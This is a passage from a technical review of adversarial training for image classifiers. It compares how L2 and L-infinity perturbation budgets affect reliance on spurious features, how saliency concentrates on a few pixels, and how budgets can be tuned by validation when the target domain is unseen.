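| L2 attack | 1.66 | 0.55 | 33% |
| L-infinity attack | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Retraining on the L2-perturbed data would keep the features' relative weights the same, but retraining on the L-infinity-perturbed data would drop the weaker feature. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves more generally that L-infinity training of a linear classifier gives zero weight to any feature whose estimated class average is smaller than the radius.

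L-infinity training helps if the spurious feature is weaker than the core feature. If the core feature is weaker, the training makes the model stop using it, even though it carries over to new data, and rely on the spurious feature instead.

The L2 attack is no longer neutral when the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. Suppose both features now average 3 for the positive class when they agree with the label, but the model gives the spurious feature a third of the other feature's weight because it is less reliable. The L2 attack again lowers the other feature by 1.34, to 1.66, and the spurious feature by 0.45, to 2.55. The spurious feature is now the clearer signal in most of the training data, which favors increasing its weight during retraining. The L-infinity attack lowers both features to 2. It also discourages reliance on the spurious feature more strongly in the few examples where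 that feature is wrong, because it moves the feature from −3 to −4, while L2 moves it only to −3.45.

### Why L2 training spreads the weight

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a regression version of this problem. The model predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$, where

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle + W.$$

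Their theorem assumes that $X$ follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and that $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. In their setting, the true weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature, so these features add no information once the core features are known. For a model with weights $\theta$, the expected squared error under the worst attack is then

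$$\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$ is the expected squared error without an attack. The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual-norm penalty again, which is exact for a linear model.

The penalty explains the difference between the norms. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same predictions. Splitting the weight halves the largest entry, which is the penalty under an L1 attack, and reduces the L2 norm, which is the penalty under an L2 attack, from 1 to 0.71. The sum of the entries, which is the penalty under an L-infinity attack, stays at 1. L1 and L2 training therefore favor using the spurious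 copy, and L-infinity training does not. An L2 attack has to divide its budget among all the features the model uses, whereas an L-infinity attack can perturb each one by the full radius.

L-infinity training favours the spurious copy if its values are larger. If the copy is three times the size of the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the copy alone gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, with a third of the penalty.

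The theorem gives only the loss, so Moayeri and colleagues minimized it numerically to compare the norms, using an example with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features as those features' share of the squared weights. Under L1 and L2, this share grew with the radius. In further L1 examples, it levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious, as expected if only the largest weight matters. Under L-infinity, the model did not use the spurious features when they had the same scale as the core features, but used them more as their scale or the radius grew.

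Moayeri and colleagues then weakened the correlation at test time. Models trained on all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core features, under all three norms. For L-infinity, they had made the spurious features three times larger, so that result shows harm only in the case where their analysis predicts it.

They list two limitations: the core and spurious features are separate inputs, and the analysis ignores errors from a finite training set. A third limitation matters more for comparing norms. In this model, ordinary training on unlimited clean data would recover $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$, which gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them, whichever norm it uses.

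### Backgrounds in trained image models

Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models published by Salman and colleagues, 10 ResNet-18s and 10 ResNet-50s. The L2 radii were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, and the L-infinity radii were 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

These budgets are unusually well matched. By volume, each L2 radius is about two-thirds to one times its L-infinity counterpart. Clean accuracy is also similar. For the ResNet-50s, it falls from 74.1% to 56.1% across the L2 radii and from 73.7% to 54.5% across the L-infinity radii, compared with 75.8% for ordinary training. So if the L2 models rely more on backgrounds, a larger budget doesn't explain it.

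Two of the tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes and compares accuracy on objects with backgrounds from their own class to accuracy on objects with random backgrounds. The Waterbirds task is to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. For this task, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on each network. The table gives the number of models that lost more accuracy than the ordinary model when the background stopped matching.

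| Test | L2 models | L-infinity models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The loss generally grew with the radius. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds cut the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7% of its value and that of the ResNet-50 with an L2 radius of 5 by 18.9%. The results for L-infinity are what one would expect if that norm had no consistent effect. (The ten models for each norm are not independent evidence, since they share two network designs and two ordinary baselines.)

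Two other tests add noise to either the object or its surroundings and compare how much each harms the model's performance. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, models trained with either norm became less sensitive to the object relative to its background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only the L2 models did. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, because a smaller change can make a background look like that of another class. This explanation fits their theory, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure the scale.

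The evidence Moayeri and colleagues draw from ObjectNet is weaker. This test set shows household objects in unusual places and positions, and 113 of its classes also occur in ImageNet. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary models did, but about the same share on ImageNet-C. They attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking spurious correlations. But the CIFAR-10 results of Li and colleagues imply that less accurate models may keep a smaller share anyway. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, which can hide core features.

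Larger networks gave mixed results for L-infinity. On a wide ResNet-50, training with an L2 radius of 5 increased the ImageNet-9 gap by half, but L-infinity training reduced the gap in some cases. Lower overall accuracy may explain part of this, because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain a real reduction.

The L2 results also agree with those of Xin and colleagues, whose sample-wise L2 training scored slightly below ordinary training on Colored MNIST and NICO. These results seem to conflict with the finding of Rebuffi and colleagues that adversarial training makes models rely less on texture, another common spurious feature, but the two-feature model suggests how both can be true. Fine texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, so even a modest perturbation budget can disrupt it, but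 a change from grass to water is far too large for any of these budgets to undo. Adversarial training can therefore reduce a model's reliance on texture without reducing its reliance on the background.

An experiment with artificial colour shifts supports the second half of this explanation. Moayeri and colleagues raised one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images by 0.25, or 64 grey levels, and made the choice of channel predict the class. They trained ordinary models and kept the correlation in the test data. A stronger correlation improved accuracy on clean images, and improved accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. A spurious feature can therefore help a model under attack as long as it still predicts the label.

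### When L-infinity training reduces reliance

A 2026 reply, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identifies conditions under which L-infinity perturbations help. Wang and colleagues study classification instead of regression, and the core feature in their setup is noisy. An ordinary classifier therefore gives the spurious feature some weight, and adversarial training can reduce that weight.

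Two quantities describe the data. The first is a feature's separability, $m = \mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the feature's class average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of its noise. A higher $m$ makes a feature easier to classify by. The core feature has separability $m_1$ and the spurious feature has separability $m_2$. The second quantity, $\zeta$, is the probability that the spurious feature agrees with the label in training. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time and does not help predict it.

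Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the model and the attack keep changing in response to each other. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Fit a linear classifier to clean data.
2. Perturb every training example with a single step against that classifier.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the perturbed data and test it on clean, balanced data.

The second classifier has the weights $w$ that maximize training accuracy,

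$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sum_a r_a\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{(\mu_a-\varepsilon\Delta)^\top w}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)\right).$$

Here $a$ runs over the group where the spurious feature agrees with the label and the group where it disagrees, $r_a$ is the share of each group, and $\mu_a$ is its average. The attack moves each example by $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\Delta$ against the label, and erf is the error function, which lies between −1 and 1. With $\varepsilon$ at zero and equal shares, the formula gives accuracy on the balanced test data. (This is the version from the appendix. The main text puts the factor of one half in the wrong place, which would allow accuracies above 100%.)

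The table shows how the norms differ when the two stages are solved for particular values. The noise has a variance of 1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 80% of the training data. The L-infinity radius is 0.5 and the L2 radius is 0.71, so both attacks have the same length. The relative weight is the spurious feature's weight divided by the core feature's.

| Class averages | Result | Clean training | L2 | L-infinity |
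|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 2, spurious 1 | Relative weight | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Core 2, spurious 1 | Balanced accuracy | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Core 1, spurious 2 | Relative weight | 0.30 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Core 1, spurious 2 | Balanced accuracy | 79.4% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

When the core feature is stronger, L-infinity perturbations nearly eliminate the spurious feature, while L2 perturbations slightly increase its weight. When the spurious feature is stronger, both perturbations cancel so much of the core feature that the new classifier relies mainly on the spurious one, and accuracy falls almost to chance. In these examples, the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain because a classifier with a strong core feature has few errors left to correct.

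Wang and colleagues map the change in balanced accuracy over a range of class averages from 0.5 to 3 and several values of $\zeta$. L2 perturbations did not improve accuracy in any consistent region. L-infinity perturbations improved it in two regimes:

- The correlation is moderate. The gain then extends over a broad range of separabilities, including some where the spurious feature is the easier one.
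- The correlation is strong but the core feature is more separable than the spurious one.

Both norms can lower accuracy when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and more separable than the core feature. In the core-1, spurious-2 example with a radius of 0.01, L-infinity perturbations slightly lower the spurious feature's relative weight when it agrees with the label in 60% of training examples, and slightly raise it at 80%.

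The theoretical maps also use that radius of 0.01, which is tiny compared with noise of variance 1. In the core-2, spurious-1 example, the L-infinity gain at this radius is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The maps therefore show the direction of the effect, but not whether it would matter in practice.

The experiments testing the theory use linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. Wang and colleagues also ran standard adversarial training, with a new attack at each step, and found similar patterns, which supports the proxy for linear models. They did not test images, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real data.

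Separability and scale also vary together in the maps. The noise always has the same variance, so a more separable feature always has a larger class average. Tripling a feature together with its noise would leave its separability unchanged but make a fixed perturbation only a third as large relative to the feature. The regimes may therefore depend partly on scale, the condition that Moayeri and colleagues identified for L-infinity.

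### Dependence on a few pixels

L-infinity training tends to drop weak features, which makes a model vulnerable when the features it still uses are corrupted. *Inequality Phenomenon in L∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that a few input features dominate the predictions of L-infinity-trained models, more so as the radius grows. Adding noise to those features, or covering them, was enough to cause many errors.

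Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, measured the concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if the model is equally sensitive to every pixel and close to 1 if a few pixels account for nearly all the sensitivity. On ImageNet-100, L-infinity training raised the index of a ResNet-18 from 0.54 to 0.93. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The index for blocks of pixels also rose on both datasets, so the influential pixels were clustered.

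This effect appears to be specific to L-infinity. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace it to the L1 penalty on the input gradient. They prove a version of this for a close relative of adversarial training, using networks with one hidden layer in the limit of unlimited data, growing width and a shrinking radius. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, L-infinity training made gradients sparser even at small radii that barely affected clean accuracy. L2 training did not increase sparsity on the Hoyer measure, another index of how concentrated the gradient is.

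Researchers first saw this concentration as an advantage. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) presents the sparser maps of influential pixels as simpler explanations of a model's decisions. Whether sparsity makes a model fragile depends on the data. On ImageNet-100, covering the most influential regions hurt the L-infinity-trained model more than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, it hurt the L-infinity-trained model less, although that model had the higher Gini index there too.

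Chen and colleagues reduced the concentration without changing the norm. They added a loss term that encourages the model's input gradient to align with an ordinary model's. On ImageNet-100, the strongest version lowered the Gini index from 0.93 to 0.69 and raised clean accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2%. Versions of the method cut the error rate under noise on the most influential pixels from around 70% to around 10%, and reduced errors on the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C by up to 21 percentage points compared with standard L-infinity training. Aligning the gradients could also bring back the ordinary model's reliance on backgrounds, but Chen and colleagues did not test accuracy when backgrounds change.

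### Do the findings conflict?

Depending on few pixels is different from depending on spurious features. In the first example of this section, L-infinity perturbations changed the ratio of the best weights from 3:1 to 2:0. This concentrated the model's sensitivity on the stronger feature, whether or not that feature was spurious. The model stopped using the spurious feature if it was the weaker one, but relied on it alone if it was the stronger one. A high Gini index therefore does not show whether the influential pixels belong to the object or the background.

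The two quantities also matter for different shifts. A model that depends on a few pixels of a bird's head will do well when the background changes but may fail when a branch hides the head. A model that spreads its weight over the bird and the water behind it will cope better with the branch but may fail when the background changes. L-infinity training can thus make a model more robust to misleading backgrounds but more fragile under occlusion.

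Moayeri et al. and Wang et al. agree that L2 training tends to increase spurious reliance in linear models and that the effect of L-infinity training depends on the features. They disagree over whether L-infinity training can reduce spurious reliance, mostly because only Wang et al.'s models use the spurious feature before adversarial training begins. Image classifiers also rely on backgrounds after ordinary training, so L-infinity training could reduce that reliance, as it may have done in the wide ResNet-50. But about half of the L-infinity models in the ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds tests relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did, and nobody has yet measured feature scale or separability in such models well enough to predict whether reliance will rise or fall on a given dataset.

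## How can the budget be tuned when the target domain is unseen?

Theory cannot yet predict which norm and radius suit a given dataset, so a designer has to train several models and choose between them by validation. The choice of validation data can matter far more than the choice of norm. On Colored MNIST, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT) scores 52.1% with validation data from the training domains and 68.4% with validation data from the test domain. ERM scores 52.0% and 58.5%, respectively.

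### Three kinds of validation data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, argues that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule makes an assumption about how the target relates to the training domains.

In training-domain validation, the designer holds back part of each training domain (20% in DomainBed), pools the held-back data, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes the target resembles the training domains.

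The designer can also validate on a separate shifted domain that matches neither the training data nor the target. If no spare domain exists, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation uses the training domains instead. For each combination of settings, the designer holds out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the rest, and averages the accuracies on the held-out domains. The designer then retrains on all the training domains with the best combination. This assumes that the training domains and the target come from one population of domains. Ye and colleagues used a fixed validation domain instead, partly because leaving domains out multiplies the number of training runs and, with only two training domains, removes much of the training data.

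Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, uses labelled data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. When they use it, they allow each method 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per combination of settings, and do not allow early stopping.

### The gap on Colored MNIST

The table gives accuracy in per cent from Xin and colleagues. Each row uses one domain for testing and the other two for training.

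| How often colour matches the label in the test domain | ERM, training-domain validation | DAT, training-domain validation | ERM, test-domain validation | DAT, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 78.5 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 79.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| Average | 52.0 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 68.4 |

A quarter of the digits in the dataset are deliberately mislabelled, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most about 75% accuracy. When the test domain is the one with misleading colours, colour matches the label in 85% of the training data. A classifier that uses only colour therefore scores 85% in training-domain validation and 10% on the test domain. Selecting the radius by training-domain validation accuracy would favour this classifier over the shape classifier, and so rule out any radius that made the model ignore colour.

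Leaving out one of the two training domains would not help either, because the colour classifier would still score 80% or 90% on the omitted domain. A useful validation domain would need colours that match the label less than 75% of the time. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* similarly uses a validation domain with a correlation strength between those of the training and test domains in its 2021 experiments with artificial correlations.

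DAT's 68.4% also averages scores from different models, because selection happens separately for each test domain. In the first two rows, DAT scores above 75%, so the selected models must be using colour, which helps there. In the third, it scores 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing between two classes. In that row, test-domain validation favours any setting that stops the model from using colour, even a radius so large that the model learns almost nothing. Xin and colleagues searched L2 radii up to 100, although any two of these images are less than 50 apart, and they do not report which radii were selected.

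*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between results under test-domain and training-domain selection to measure how much test information may have leaked. By this measure, the possible leak is 16.3 points for DAT and 6.5 for ERM. The paper recommends choosing settings on several test domains at once, because it is harder to fit them all by selection.

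On Terra Incognita, test-domain validation raises ERM's accuracy from 42.2% to 45.3% and DAT's from 42.7% to 46.1%. Both gains are several times the difference between the methods.

The best radius reported in a study is best only for the data used to select it. Validation on the training domains will usually lead to a very small radius or none, because larger radii tend to reduce accuracy on clean source images. On CIFAR-10, for example, it would lead to ordinary training instead of L2 adversarial training with a radius of 0.1, and accuracy on corrupted images would be almost nine points lower.

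### How the sensitivity studies chose their radii

Because Kireev and colleagues had chosen their radii using the test corruptions, they repeated the search on four extra corruptions from the same benchmark: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The new search chose the same radii for L2, L-infinity and RLAT, except for L-infinity on ImageNet-100, where the radius changed but the test accuracy did not. They attribute this to searching only a few values of one setting, which leaves little room to overfit.

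The check is reassuring about corruptions, but the extra corruptions closely resemble the originals, as speckle noise does the other noise types in the test. Results on other shifts are less encouraging. With radii chosen on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, L2, L-infinity and ordinary training all scored 33.2% on artistic renditions. Rebuffi and colleagues found a gain on renditions using a much larger L-infinity radius, 4/255. The networks and training sets also differed, but Kireev and colleagues agree that choosing settings on the target datasets could have improved every method.

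Xin and colleagues used training-domain validation for PACS and Terra Incognita, a separate shifted domain for NICO, and the test domain for Colored MNIST. They also searched different L2 radii for each dataset and method:

| Dataset | DAT | Sample-wise | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.1 to 100 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.1 to 100 |
| NICO | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| PACS | 0.1 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 100 |
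| Terra Incognita | 0.32 to 5.0 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 3.2 |

On PACS, DAT had larger radii than sample-wise training, the reverse of NICO, so any difference between their results could again be due to the radii. Xin and colleagues do not explain how they set the ranges. If they looked at test accuracy when setting them, the ranges depend on test data, whatever validation data they used afterwards.

### How a search can create a winner

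A search can favour one norm by trying more settings for it, even if both norms are equally good. If every setting has the same true accuracy and each measurement has a standard deviation of one point, the best of nine measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of three about 0.8. Xin and colleagues tried nine combinations of radius and step size for L2 and three for L-infinity, so their search gave L2 an advantage of roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

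On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues tried eight L-infinity radii and four L2 radii. Having more radii to choose from favours L-infinity, so the difference in number does not explain L2's small lead. The range of radii also matters, because trying more of them does not help if none are in the best region.

The number of repeated runs limits which differences a study can detect. If accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation $s$, a true difference $h$ between two methods equals twice its standard error when each method has

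$$n = 8\left(\frac{s}{h}\right)^2$$

runs. With the standard deviation of 0.2 points that Kireev and colleagues measured for RLAT on CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.7 points needs only one run of each method, but a difference of 0.2 points needs eight.

Results on NICO are far noisier. If ERM's uncertainty of 1.6 points is a standard error over three repeats, the standard deviation is about 2.8 points. Detecting a one-point difference would then take about 60 runs of each method, and detecting DAT's half-point lead over ERM about 250.

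The baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the new method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter combinations for every method, including ERM, on each test domain. They then repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, because ordinary error bars don't include the variation due to luck in the search. Their ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method they list, and also beat the best listed methods on VLCS and OfficeHome. Their larger network and data augmentation probably account for part of this, but a new method would have looked better against a weaker ERM.

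### Training on both norms

A designer who cannot decide between the norms could train on both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways of doing this. One averages the losses under the separate attacks, and the other trains each image on whichever attack raises its loss most. For L2 and L-infinity alone, the two objectives for an image are

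$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2} L(x+\delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_\infty} L(x+\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\delta\in B_2(\varepsilon_2)\,\cup\,B_\infty(\varepsilon_\infty)} L(x+\delta).$$

One attempt to make a model robust to several norms at once failed even on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 results in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) show the conflict between norms. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

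| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 4.5 |
| L2 | 89.4 | 28.8 | 65.8 | 3.7 |
| Average of L1, L2 and L-infinity | 86.0 | 34.1 | 65.7 | 16.9 |

Averaging kept L2 training's robustness to L2 attacks but lost almost 11 points against L-infinity attacks. It also took about four times as long as training on one norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) proposed multi steepest descent (MSD) to reduce such trade-offs. At each step, MSD computes an L1, an L2 and an L-infinity update and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

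Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to others. According to Kireev and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that training with a pixel norm can help against attacker-optimized elastic distortions and JPEG compression. But the benefit did not always transfer, and the training sometimes reduced robustness to other perturbations.

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treated each attack as a training domain. They added a risk extrapolation (REx) penalty, equal to a weight times the variance of the loss across attacks. This discourages the model from doing well on easy attacks at the expense of hard ones. On CIFAR-10, adding REx to training on the average loss across attacks raised accuracy under the worst of all their attacks from 14.2% to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8%. L-infinity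 training alone reached 16.9% on the same worst-case measure.

All of these results measure robustness to attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested on corrupted images without attacks, and the hedge did not help there. On CIFAR-10-C, L-infinity training scored 52.3%, compared with 42.1% for MSD and 51.2% for MSD with REx.

Those figures may be unreliable, however, because the undefended network scored only 21.8%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary model of Kireev and colleagues. It classified only 31.7% of brightened images correctly, although brightening barely affects most models. A fault in the test seems likely, and it could have affected some models more than others. The experiment also used the usual defence radii for training (8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2), so it does not show how a hedge would work at small radii.

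Two other works include corruptions in their tests of multi-norm training. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) concludes that such training generalizes to some extent beyond the perturbations it uses, but the paper's worst-case score excludes the corruptions. *RAMP* (2024) includes both average accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under unseen attacks in what it calls universal robustness. Neither conclusion is a reason to expect training on both norms to beat a well-tuned single norm on a new domain.

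Taking the worse of the two attacks also creates a practical problem. If the radii give the two norm balls equal volume and the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the L-infinity attack raises the linearized loss about 1.6 times as much as the L2 attack. The model would then train almost entirely on L-infinity perturbations. Tuning the norms separately and choosing between them by validation is simpler, and it shows whether the norm makes any difference.

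### A tuning procedure for 224-by-224 images

The following procedure is for sample-wise training with three training domains. No study has tested it as a whole, so each step includes its own support.

1. Choose the validation domains. Use leave-one-domain-out validation if the target could plausibly be another domain of the same kind. If the concern is a misleading correlation, find or build a domain where that correlation is much weaker. The Colored MNIST results support this step. How closely a validation domain resembles the target is a matter of judgement.

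2. Set matched grids of radii. The table uses L-infinity radii that double each time, with L2 radii of equal volume. Logarithmic spacing is sensible because the best radii in earlier studies differ by large factors. The range covers the small radii that suited corrupted ImageNet-100 images and the 4/255 that helped with artwork. Matching by volume is a convention. All radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, before any standardization.

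| L-infinity radius (divided by 255) | L-infinity step (divided by 255) | L2 radius | L2 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.95 | 1.47 |

3. Tie the step size to the radius. The table assumes four PGD steps from a random start, each half the radius, or $\alpha = 2\varepsilon/T$ in general. Four such steps can cross the whole perturbation set. There is good evidence that a search that stops short acts like a smaller radius, but the factor of 2 is a judgement. Normalize the L2 gradient, or the step size will not control the distance.

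4. Give every method the same number of trials. Three combinations of learning rate and weight decay at each of the seven radii make 21 trials per norm, so ERM should also get 21 combinations. The practice of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz supports equal trials, and 21 is close to their 20.

5. Extend both grids if either norm does best at the end of its range. Kireev and colleagues extended their grids in this way, but separately for each method. Adding the same number of radii to both norms, and the same number of trials to ERM, keeps the comparison fair.

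6. Repeat the best setting of each norm and of ERM with at least five new seeds (starting values for the random choices in training), and compare only the new runs, because the search has already favoured lucky ones. Five is a compromise with cost. On data as noisy as NICO, two methods would still need to differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

7. Prefer ERM if neither norm clearly beats it, and prefer the smaller radius if two radii are nearly tied. This is a judgement, based on the cost of the attacks and the usual loss of clean accuracy. If another labelled domain is available, test the final choice on it once.

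The search in steps 1 to 4 requires 189 training runs, because each of the 63 trials needs one run per omitted domain. On ImageNet-100, ordinary training took Kireev and colleagues 3.9 hours on one GPU, and training with a one-step attack took 5.8 hours. If each further attack step adds 1.9 hours, the whole search at that scale would take about 1,700 hours. Using a single fixed validation domain would cut this to about 570 hours. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on a small dataset such as PACS should take much less time.

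With only one training domain, no domain can be held out for validation. Synthetic corruptions can replace a validation domain if the expected shift is noise, blur or compression, but they are a poor substitute if it is artwork or new backgrounds. In those cases, collecting a few dozen labelled images from a similar domain may be a better use of effort than searching a finer grid of budgets.
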